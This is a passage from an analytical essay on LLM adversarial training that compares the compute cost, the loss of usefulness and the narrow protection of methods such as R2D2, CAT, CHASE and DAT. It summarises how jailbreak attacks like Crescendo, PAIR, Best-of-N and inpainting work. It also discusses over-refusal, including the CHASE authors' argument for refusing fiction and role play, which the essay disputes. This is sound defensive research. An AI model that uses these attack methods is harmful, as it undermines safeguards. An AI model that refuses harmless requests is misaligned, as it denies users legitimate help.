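In the first row, R2D2 uses five GCG steps of 514 passes each, and nearly all of those passes test candidate prompts. The embedding attacks use ten steps of two passes each. The totals are 2,570 and 20 passes, which gives the reported 128.5-fold reduction per attack.

The better-known figure, 299 times less compute for the whole run, compares CAPO with R2D2. The same table gives a ratio of about 708 for CAT. Both ratios assume that R2D2 ran for 2,000 iterations, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 500, which would lower the ratios to about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT. Clock time supports the lower ratio for CAT. Its 780 updates take 42 minutes at 3.2 seconds each, and R2D2's 128 GPU-hours are about 185 times that. Fu and Wang later timed CAT on six models at between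 6 and 17 minutes.

The estimated compute savings from latent adversarial training depend heavily on the measure used. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Most of the difference is probably due to parallelism, which the pass count ignores. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes over candidate versions of the same prompt, which a GPU can process in large batches. The latent attack's steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the change that the previous step produced. Half of its passes are also backward passes, which take roughly twice as much arithmetic as forward passes. Both methods also spend time on ordinary training, which narrows the gap further.

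GPU-hours are the better guide to a budget, and the latent method still needs very few of them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 on eight GPUs for less than 12 hours, or under 96 GPU-hours. The latent method used a thirty-sixth of that, which is under 3 GPU-hours.

In July 2026, He, Lin and colleagues still described the compute required for adversarial training as prohibitive at modern scales in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They studied classifiers built from language models and estimated that an eight-step latent attack accounts for about two-thirds of the training compute. By pruning the model used to compute the attacks and training far fewer weights, they cut the compute per step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

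Two-thirds sounds like a lot, but it means that training with the attack costs about three times as much as training without it. Other setups cost more. CAPO's total works out at 24 passes per example, 20 of them for the attack, which makes a factor of 6. Sheshadri and colleagues report 9 times the passes of plain refusal training. The effect on a developer's whole bill depends on how much of post-training it attacks. If a share $s$ of the compute goes to examples that receive attacks, and the attack multiplies their cost by $m$, then

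$$\text{new cost} = \big(1 + s\,(m-1)\big) \times \text{old cost}.$$

If $s$ is 5%, a figure chosen for illustration, the cost of training rises by 10% for $m=3$, 25% for $m=6$ and 40% for $m=9$. These percentages don't depend on model size, because a larger model raises the cost of the attack and the rest of training in the same proportion. An increase of 10% to 40% is a real expense, but companies accept increases of that size for things they want.

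### The timing argument

By July 2024, both CAT and targeted latent adversarial training were public. If compute had been the main obstacle, developers would probably have adopted them over the following release cycles. More than two years later, the documentation of frontier models still shows little sign of them. Developers probably knew about the methods, since the R2D2 and CAT papers each had a co-author at Microsoft and the targeted latent adversarial training paper had one at Anthropic.

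The argument has two weaknesses. It treats a lack of documented use as a lack of use, and it assumes that methods that need little compute and work well on small models will do the same on large ones. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to try models with 70 billion or more parameters but didn't have the compute. The formula above suggests that the relative compute would stay about the same, but it doesn't show whether ten attack steps would still be enough. Even so, the timing makes it hard to attribute the lack of adoption to the GPU cost of the training runs themselves.

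### Costs outside the GPU bill

The final training run is a small part of the compute needed to develop and test a method. One CAT run takes well under an hour, but Xhonneux and colleagues spent at least 1,904 GPU-hours on all their experiments. They list the number of settings that need careful selection as a limitation of the method. Running one GCG attack on each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, at 20 minutes per attack, takes 133 GPU-hours, slightly more than the entire R2D2 training run. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on only 40 behaviours because of the compute required.

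A developer would have to repeat much of this for every release, because attacks computed against one set of weights become outdated when the weights change, and good settings may not carry over. Fu and Wang gave six models the same attack limit and the same weight on the adversarial loss. The win rate they used to measure usefulness fell from 91% to 77% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 91% to 16% on Mistral 7B. An engineer who tuned CAT on one model and reused the settings on the next could make a product much less useful. Combining methods can also cause problems. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to add latent attacks to R2D2 and found the training unstable.

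Adversarial training is harder to add to reinforcement learning. The published methods train on a fixed harmful reply and a fixed safe one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model (a second model that scores them) or another grader judges them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A gradient attack needs a harmful reply to aim at, which this process doesn't supply. It also needs gradients while the model is answering, and the software that generates replies quickly normally doesn't compute them. Developers would have to rebuild part of the pipeline and maintain it as the rest changes.

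*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives compute figures for adversarially training models that score text, including reward models. Training a 3-billion-weight reward model against four kinds of attack took about 9 hours on 4 H100 GPUs, or 36 GPU-hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning with models of 3 and 8 billion weights took 80 and 144 GPU-hours on a different GPU, the L40S. Adversarially training the reward model therefore seems to need a manageable amount of compute relative to the reinforcement learning that uses it, though the two GPUs aren't equivalent and a robust reward model doesn't make the chat model itself robust. Model size was also a poor predictor of compute, since a 0.6-billion-weight model that ranks search results took 160 GPU-hours.

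The engineering cost to a company is much less clear. The papers on R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training include no developer's estimate of the staff time, the delay to a release or the upkeep, so the claim that these costs were too high is an inference. It is a reasonable one, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's later decision to build and train GPT-Red, an automated attacker that must have needed a good deal of engineering. A company that will pay for that work can afford to run CAT, so "too expensive" would have to mean too expensive for the protection it provides.

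### What would revive the explanation

A published run at 70 billion weights or more could support the view that training costs too much if it showed that protection at that size needs far more attack steps, or far more attacked examples, than at 7 billion. A comparison of methods at equal protection could also support it. The savings reported so far are based on the cost of finishing a run, and the resulting models resist different attacks to different degrees. If training with embedding and latent attacks could not match the protection that training with text searches gives against a determined attacker, the relevant cost would be that of the text search, and the $2.6 million in the scenario above would matter again.

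Evidence could also come from a developer reporting that it tried one of these methods on a production model and dropped it because tuning delayed releases or because the attack didn't work with its reinforcement-learning software. Such a report would establish that the methods take too much engineering work, even though GPU costs have fallen.

Jain and colleagues worried that adversarial training might have to start in pretraining, where it would multiply the cost of the most expensive stage of building a model. CAT and related methods avoid this by attacking a few thousand examples late in training. If lasting robustness turned out to require attacks throughout pretraining, those savings would no longer help much, because even tripling the cost of pretraining a frontier model would be enormously expensive.

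## The view that ordinary usefulness suffers

On this view, developers decided that the protection from adversarial training didn't justify making their models less useful for ordinary requests. People send a chatbot far more harmless requests than attacks, and they judge it on its answers to the harmless ones. A loss of usefulness would therefore be a reason to reject the training even if it were free.

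### How a model learns to refuse too much

R2D2 and CAT train the model to answer every attacked prompt with one fixed refusal. The loss measures only how likely that refusal is, so the model learns to refuse based on whichever feature of the prompt makes refusing easiest, which may not be harm. Many harmful requests in HarmBench are commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". If the harmless examples in the training mix rarely take that form, the model can lower its loss by refusing blunt commands.

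While chatting with the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that its refusals depended on how a request was worded. It refused both "Tell me a story" and a request for bomb-making instructions worded the same way, but answered either one when it began with "Could you please". This made the model less useful and less safe. Politely reworded HarmBench requests, with no attack added, succeeded against R2D2 12.5% of the time, and the true rate may be higher because the classifier sometimes marked harmful answers as safe.

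Adversarial training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests because of their topic. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, studied requests that look harmful but aren't, such as how to kill garden weeds. Before adversarial training, the model's activations for these "pseudo-harmful" requests were close to those for plainly harmless ones. Afterwards, they had moved into the region between harmless and harmful. Yi and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to this shift.

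Supervised data, loss cut-offs and preference losses are meant to keep the model useful. However, supervised training on ordinary conversations preserves usefulness only on the kinds of request those conversations contain. Cut-offs and CAPO's preference loss limit how far training pushes the model towards refusing, but they don't control which feature of a prompt triggers refusal.

### Usefulness tests that left the refusals switched off

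Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers a stronger model grades out of 10. They compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and concluded that the training preserved general performance. But the natural comparison for R2D2 was Zephyr 7B. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran MT-Bench on both, Zephyr scored 7.28 and R2D2 scored 5.74, a gap about three times as large.

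Earlier work measured usefulness in a flawed way. A deployed chatbot puts every message into a chat template, a set of markers that shows the model where the user's message starts and ends and where its reply should begin. Researchers used the template when they tested safety but left it out of standard usefulness benchmarks such as MMLU. Without it, a chat model behaves more like a plain text predictor, so a model that refuses nearly everything in conversation can still score well. ARC, a set of science questions, compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model has no chance to refuse.

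Xhonneux and colleagues ran two tests with the template. They wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as HarmBench prompts, such as how to bake a chocolate cake or kill a Linux process, and checked the replies by hand. They also asked most of the models 5,700 MMLU questions and counted refusals. The MMLU scores in the table come from the standard test without the template.

| Model | Training | MMLU, % | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered, of 40 | MMLU questions refused, of 5,700 |
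|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 40 | 0 |
| | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 17 | 308 |
| | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 39 or 40 | 217 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 39 | 0 |
| | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 26 | 20 |
| | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 36 | 2 |
| Gemma 2B | original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 40 | 0 |
| | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 40 | 5 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 40 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 40 | 0 |
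| | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 39 | not reported |
| | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 38 | not reported |

(The published figure for Zephyr with CAT is 99%, which matches no whole number out of 40.)

Over-refusal may not show up in MMLU scores measured without the chat template. R2D2 scored higher than Zephyr on MMLU but refused more than half of 40 harmless requests when the template was used. CAT and CAPO did much better, though Phi-3-mini trained with CAT answered only 26 of the 40. Zephyr trained with CAT answered almost all of the 40 but still refused 217 exam questions, or 3.8%. MT-Bench scores, which are measured with the template, fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points in every CAT and CAPO run. On Zephyr, CAT lowered the score slightly more than R2D2 did.

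### Latent attacks and requests that look harmful

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how latent adversarial training affected scores on MMLU and a single-turn version of MT-Bench, and compliance with harmless requests. GPT-4 wrote those requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. The figures below are out of 100, and those for the modified models are averages over three training runs.

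| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | original | 46.4 | 63.3 | 97.6 |
| | R2D2 | 44.1 | 56.9 | 93.8 |
| | refusal training, embedding attacks | 44.8 | 62.2 | 94.4 |
| | refusal training, embedding and latent attacks | above 44.8 | 58.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | original | 63.8 | 83.9 | 100.0 |
| | refusal training | 63.9 | 83.6 | 100.0 |
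| | refusal training, embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 | 82.9 | 99.8 |

The Llama 2 compliance figures don't support a ranking, because plain refusal training had the lowest compliance at 93.6% and the standard errors run from 1.6 to 3.5 points. The Llama 3 results are clearer. Refusal training alone barely lowered scores, so the attacks account for the loss of 2.5 points on MMLU and one point on MT-Bench, while compliance hardly changed.

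Yi and colleagues got a very different result for the same method on the same model. They used 130 pseudo-harmful requests from OR-Bench and a judge model that counted evasive answers as refusals. The original Llama 3 8B refused 10.0% of the requests, and the version with targeted latent adversarial training refused 44.6%. MMLU scores hardly changed, at 62.2 compared with 62.6. The most likely reason for the different result is that the two groups tested different kinds of request. The trained model answered requests that shared only the style of harmful ones but often refused those that shared their vocabulary. The stricter judge probably widened the gap.

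### Post-aware calibration

Yi and colleagues tried to undo this damage after training. Their own version of latent adversarial training removes from the model's activations a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. They then add post-aware calibration, which works while the model is answering. At each chosen layer, a linear classifier reads the request's activation $H$ and estimates the probability that the request is pseudo-harmful:

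$$P = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W H + b).$$

$W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset. If $P$ exceeds a threshold $P_0$ set close to zero, the method shifts the activation just far enough to bring the probability down to the threshold:

$$\tilde{H} = H + \delta\,\frac{W}{|W|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - W H - b}{|W|}.$$

Suppose $WH+b$ is 2, a probability of 88%, and the threshold is 1%, whose inverse sigmoid is −4.6. If $|W|$ is 2, the activation moves 3.3 units in the direction the classifier associates with harmless requests. The model's weights don't change.

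The next table gives the share of OR-Bench requests that each model refused and the success rate of the simple adaptive attack that CAT had stopped on Phi-3-mini. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused: original | Refused: trained | Refused: trained and calibrated | Attack success: trained | Attack success: trained and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 67.9 | 13.8 |
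| Mistral 7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 | 10.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Calibration removed much of the over-refusal, but all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless requests as before training. It also more than doubled the attack's success rate on Mistral. A plausible reason is that the classifier learns to tell pseudo-harmful requests from harmless ones but not from harmful ones, so it may also push the model to comply with real attacks. On Llama 3, calibration made the attack far less successful, which is hard to explain for a method designed to reduce refusals.

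The Llama 3 figure is also uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives a refusal rate of 26.2% for the calibrated model, not 36.2%. At 26.2%, the model would refuse less often than with any other latent method in that comparison. At 36.2%, it would refuse more often than with ReFAT, an earlier method with a 29.2% refusal rate.

### CHASE: refusing fiction

Reinforcement learning brings a related problem. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, a paper from June, trained an attacking model and a defending model in turn. The attacker, a version of Hermes 4 with 14 billion weights, rewrites harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct will answer them. It sees no jailbreak templates or examples, and its instructions ask only for a rewrite that keeps the original intent. It has to discover everything else through its reward:

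$$R = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2} \times I.$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it answers, $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and $I$ measures how fully the answer fulfils the original request. Because the terms are multiplied, an attacker gains little by dropping the harmful part of the request to get a fluent answer. A bypass score of 0.9 and an intent score of 0.1 give a product of only 0.09, whereas their average would be 0.5.

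The defender then trains in two stages. The first stage uses reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had got past the defender. The reward is zero for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more for a refusal that gives reasons and points to something constructive. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites it had answered before. In the second stage, the researchers sample many replies, keep the best refusals and train on them directly. The mixture has equal parts refusals of rewrites, refusals of plain harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless ones. That makes two refusals for every helpful answer, although the paper describes the balance as one to one.

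Markasserithodi and colleagues tested transfer with five attacks that the defender had not been trained against: PAIR; AutoDAN; TAP, which searches a branching tree of rewrites; PAP, which uses persuasion techniques; and translation into languages with little training data. They also used the same pipeline to train a second defender on prompts collected from PAIR. The table shows StrongReject scores averaged over two sets of 100 requests. The scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer.

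| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on PAIR prompts gave strong protection against PAIR and little against other attacks. Training on the attacker's own discoveries gave moderate protection against four of the five attacks and cut the mean score by 43.2%. Two more rounds increased the reduction to 76.0%.

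The usefulness figures are from the first round, so it is unclear how much the extra protection from later rounds reduced usefulness. After the first round, the defender refused none of 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, but its MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in maths, science and the humanities. It answered 111 of 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones.

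| Kind of safe prompt | Answered, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 24 |
| Definitions | 19 |
| Historical events | 17 |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 11 |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 11 |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 10 |
| Harmless targets | 7 |
| Figurative language | 6 |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 4 |
| Safe contexts such as games and stories | 2 |

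Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this loss of usefulness is a strength, because the refused prompts cluster around fiction, role play and games, the same framings that jailbreaks use. They cite a 2023 study in which 98% of the jailbreak prompts found in circulation relied on some kind of pretence. Their defender did learn a consistent rule and refused 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

The argument doesn't explain the rest of their data well. The defender also refused about three-quarters of the prompts with figurative language or harmless targets, which aren't role play. Hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time, so the model refused novelists and game players without fully stopping attackers. They concede that the defender responds to how someone frames a request rather than what the person intends. The XSTest breakdown covers only the trained model, so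 some of these refusals may already have been present in Llama 3.1.

### What one percentage point costs

The 98% figure is the share of jailbreaks that use pretence. A developer deciding whether to refuse fiction needs the share of fictional requests that are jailbreaks, which depends on how common each kind of request is. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts in a day. If 5% of the harmless requests involve fiction or role play, the chatbot receives 500,000 of them alongside 980 jailbreaks that use pretence, so about one fictional request in 510 is an attack.

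Now suppose that adversarial training raises wrongful refusals by a single percentage point across all harmless requests, and cuts the success rate of attacks from 20% to 2%. The harm and the benefit are

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100{,}000 \text{ people wrongly refused}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.18 = 180 \text{ attacks stopped}.$$

The developer turns away about 556 people for each attack it stops. If the attacks are ten times rarer, the figure is about 5,560.

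Whether 556 wrongful refusals are too many depends on what the attacks seek. Accepting them makes sense to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent rude limericks. Someone who is wrongly refused can also often get an answer by rewording the request, as with the "Could you please" trick on R2D2, while a determined attacker will try again after a failure, so the number of attacks stopped for good may be below 180. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should train hard against a few catastrophic topics and use lighter methods for the rest.

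A test with 40 harmless requests can't detect a one-point rise in the refusal rate. CHASE's clean result on 100 Alpaca prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%, or 300,000 wrongful refusals a day in the example above. Companies with millions of users can measure changes that small, which academic groups usually can't, so developers may have seen losses in usefulness that never appeared in the papers.

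### Whether better tuning removes the loss

Defenders of adversarial training reply that the loss comes from crude early settings. Xhonneux and colleagues say that limited compute kept them from searching settings thoroughly, and they expect a thorough search to find better trade-offs. Their results partly support the reply. On Phi-3-mini, switching from CAT to CAPO raised the number of harmless requests answered from 26 to 36 out of 40 and reduced PAIR's success rate from 40% to zero. On Llama 2, CAT lowered MMLU and MT-Bench scores by 0.2 points each and still cut GCG's success rate to 5%. The best published case for tuning is the Llama 3 result from Sheshadri and colleagues, who penalised drift from the original model's predictions. GCG's success rate fell below 1%, and compliance fell by only 0.2 points. OpenAI also claims that training models against GPT-Red left their capabilities unchanged.

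How much usefulness suffers depends heavily on the training settings. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the attack limit and the strength of the preference loss. Changing the attack limit alone moved the MMLU score between 0 and about 39%, which is roughly the original model's score. The most robust setting scored 0, which is worse than guessing. A company could run hundreds of such trials and keep the best model.

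Better settings have mostly increased usefulness while weakening protection, which is evidence against the reply. Calibrating Mistral reduced refusals but let more attacks succeed, and the ER-CAT run that made Vicuna much more useful also doubled PAIR's success rate. The Llama 3 result looks weaker once the OR-Bench refusals are counted. On Qwen2 7B, Yi and colleagues avoided the usual loss of usefulness, with refusals of pseudo-harmful requests rising only from 28.5% to 29.7%, but PAIR still succeeded 73.6% of the time, down from 84.2%.

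Lost usefulness is a better explanation than compute for why nobody shipped the 2024 algorithms as published. A product that refuses to tell a story is unsellable, and a drop of one or two points on MT-Bench could put a model behind its competitors. Lost usefulness explains less well why developers would have given up on the approach, since the amount lost varies widely with the loss function, data and settings, which developers control.

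## The view that protection does not extend to new attacks

Even if a developer found settings that kept its model useful, it would still need to know which attacks the model now resisted. On the narrow-protection view, the model resists only the attacks it trained on and their close relatives. The developer would be giving up some usefulness for protection that lasts only until attackers notice that other attacks work.

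### A sample of attacks against an attacker's choice

The inner maximum of the min-max objective covers every change that an attacker may make, but in practice methods approximate it with one kind of search, such as GCG in R2D2 or a search for small embedding shifts in CAT. The model therefore trains on attacks from a single source, while an attacker can use any text. If gibberish suffixes stop working, the attacker can try persuasion, another language or a long conversation.

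An average attack success rate hides this problem. If a model stops nine kinds of attack completely and always fails against a tenth kind, the average is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth kind succeeds every time.

The model may also learn the form of the attacks in its training sample instead of what makes them harmful. One sign of this is that R2D2 refuses the prompt "Tell me a story." Another is that in the CHASE experiments, a model trained on PAIR prompts resisted PAIR, but persuasion attacks succeeded almost as often as before. Wallace and colleagues describe similar overfitting in models trained on fixed collections of attacks.

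### R2D2 against unfamiliar attacks

In their own results, Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot. In these three attacks, a language model writes prompts that read like ordinary English, unlike most GCG suffixes. They suggested that developers might have to train on several diverse attacks for protection to generalise. Every model they tested in the benchmark did poorly against at least one attack.

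Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested R2D2 independently. They attacked 59 models with up to 5 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone, and picked three vulnerable ones for R2D2 training: H2O-Danube3 with 0.5 and 4 billion weights, and StableLM 2 with 1.6 billion. They replaced GCG as the training attack with SimpleAdaptive, which places the harmful request in an elaborate template and optimises a suffix to follow it.

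They then ran 12 attacks using 70 harmful questions, five from each of 14 risk categories, and HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. R2D2 cut the average attack success rate from 58% to 10%, but the table shows that the reduction was uneven. The figures before training are averages of the published rates for the three models.

| Attack | Before R2D2, % | After R2D2, % |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleAdaptive (the training attack) | 49 | 0 |
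| AutoDAN | 52 | near 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 65 | near 0 |
| PEZ, GBDA and UAT (gradient-guided token searches) | 57 to 61 | near 0 |
| PAIR | 81 | 21 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 50 | 19 |
| Crescendo (several turns) | 43 | almost unchanged |

Crescendo opens with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request one message at a time. R2D2 trained the models on single messages, so the training included no examples of refusing at the end of a conversation that had started innocently. After training, PAIR, PAP and Crescendo account for roughly 70% of the successes that remain across the 12 attacks. The 10% average is the success rate to expect from an attacker who picks a method at random, but the defence would hardly hinder one who used Crescendo.

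The same table counts against the strict version of the narrow-protection view, because PAIR and PAP lost well over half their successes although neither resembles SimpleAdaptive. Some of that gain probably did not come from adversarial training. Before R2D2, the three models answered 62% of the harmful questions with no attack at all, so almost any training on refusals would have helped them. Wang and colleagues did not include a version trained on refusals alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from refusal training.

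Their results for other defences make R2D2 look less attractive to a developer. A filter that looks for stretches of improbable text cut GCG's success to almost nothing across the 59 models, and it also worked well against AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive. It made almost no difference to PAIR or PAP. The filter therefore already blocks many of the attacks that R2D2 stops best, without changing the model's weights. R2D2 would mostly add partial protection against PAIR and PAP, and the developer would have to decide whether that was worth the lost usefulness.

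### Distributional adversarial training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, propose an explanation for why protection stays narrow and a method to widen it. Two of them, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, had also helped develop CAT. The paper starts from the observation that a model may refuse a carefully optimised attack and then answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These prompts are ordinary sentences that lie just outside the training set.

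Their diagnosis compares two averages of the worst-case loss $W$ from the min-max objective:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[W(\theta;x,y)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[W(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The population risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ averages over $q$, the distribution of natural-language prompts and replies. Training can only lower the empirical risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}$, which averages over a finite dataset $D$. A model can thus fail because the attack step misses the worst change to a given prompt or because the dataset lacks whole kinds of prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that CAT and related methods address the first problem but neglect the second.

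They also distinguish two kinds of dangerous prompt. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk in one model and rarely works on others. They put most GCG suffixes in this group. A data-specific prompt tends to come before a harmful reply in natural language, so it should work on many models trained on similar text.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), goes looking for data-specific prompts:

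1. Take a harmful reply from HarmBench's training set.
2. Ask a diffusion language model to write prompts that would lead to it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it predicts replies from prompts. A diffusion model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text, so a researcher can fix the reply and let the model fill in the prompt, a procedure called inpainting. Hu and colleagues used LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights, and sampled 1,000 prompts for each behaviour.
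3. Try every prompt on the model that needs protecting, and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers. This left 1,600 prompts in all.
4. Run CAT on those prompts.

Both DAT and the CAT baseline used a slightly modified version of CAT. This version removed the limit on the length of the embedding shifts, so only the number of attack steps constrained the attack. It also dropped the cut-offs on the losses and replaced supervised training on ordinary conversations with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions.

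A short theorem supports the approach. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between the true distribution of prompts for a harmful reply and the diffusion model's version of it. The distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

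where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on the diffusion model's prompts. For each harmful reply, the average loss under one distribution can differ from the average under the other by at most $2M$ times the distance between them, and averaging over replies gives the bound.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems. Two averages of a loss between $-M$ and $M$ cannot differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues assume a value for $\varepsilon$ without measuring it. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, but the loss they train on has no lower limit without the cut-offs. Keeping the best 16 prompts out of 1,000 also changes the distribution that the theorem describes. More importantly, the population risk weights prompts by how often they occur, but an attacker can use a rare one.

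The experiments are stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a separate benchmark. Besides GCG and PAIR, they ran three attacks that use many attempts. "Direct" sends the request unchanged and samples 1,000 replies. Best-of-N sends 1,000 randomly altered copies, with scrambled words and odd capitals. "Inpainting" uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. A behaviour counted as broken if any attempt scored above 0.5 on StrongReject. The last column gives the share of XSTest prompts the model answered, as a measure of usefulness. All figures are percentages.

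| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| | circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| | diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
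| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

(Circuit breakers are a rival method that trains a model to divert the internal activations behind harmful output. Its XSTest score is not comparable, because its training data included XSTest.)

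The older methods illustrate the narrow-protection view better than the HarmBench results do. CAT made Llama 3 look nearly safe against the first four attacks, but inpainting then broke it on 88 of 100 behaviours. MixAT, which mixes several kinds of attack during training, still failed on 77. Mazeika and colleagues had proposed training on more varied attacks, but this was not enough when the variety was of the wrong kind.

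DAT did far better on the combined score, but nearly all of its advantage comes from inpainting, which Hu and colleagues also used to make DAT's training prompts. The share of behaviours on which at least one of the other four attacks succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their rates, so on Llama 3 it is at most 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT. DAT may therefore be another model that resists mainly the kind of attack it trained on. Tests on the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the work would help to settle this, but Hu and colleagues did not run them. The best evidence of wider protection is on Qwen, where PAIR's success rate was 14% against CAT and zero against DAT, and Best-of-N's was 11% against CAT and 2% against DAT. However, the embedding attack used in training ran for 40 steps for DAT and 20 for CAT, which could explain part of the difference.

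Two further experiments on Llama 3 show which ingredients matter. Training on the diffusion prompts without the embedding attack held inpainting to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%, so each ingredient covers a weakness that the other leaves open. The number and quality of the prompts also mattered. Going from one prompt per behaviour to 16 reduced inpainting's success from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the model resisted inpainting on only 39% of behaviours, worse than the 46% it managed after training on a single good prompt. (The 22% doesn't match the 32% in the main results, although both runs used 16 prompts per behaviour. The models in this experiment answered only about 40% of XSTest, which suggests different settings.)

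The usefulness problem remains with DAT. It answered as few XSTest prompts as CAT on Llama 3 and fewer on Qwen, so part of its gain on Qwen may come from refusing more. Hu and colleagues varied the settings on Llama 3 and found that DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at any given level of compliance. When they tuned it to comply about as often as the original model, it was only as robust as the older adversarial-training methods. In the main results for Llama 3, none of those methods resisted inpainting on more than 23 of 100 behaviours.

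### How weak tests flatter a defence

It took until 2026 for a published test to show CAT failing this badly. A year earlier, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, had explained why this could happen. An attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can fail. If $F^*$ is the worst failure that any allowed input can cause, then

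$$F_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; F^* \;\le\; F_{\text{certificate}}.$$

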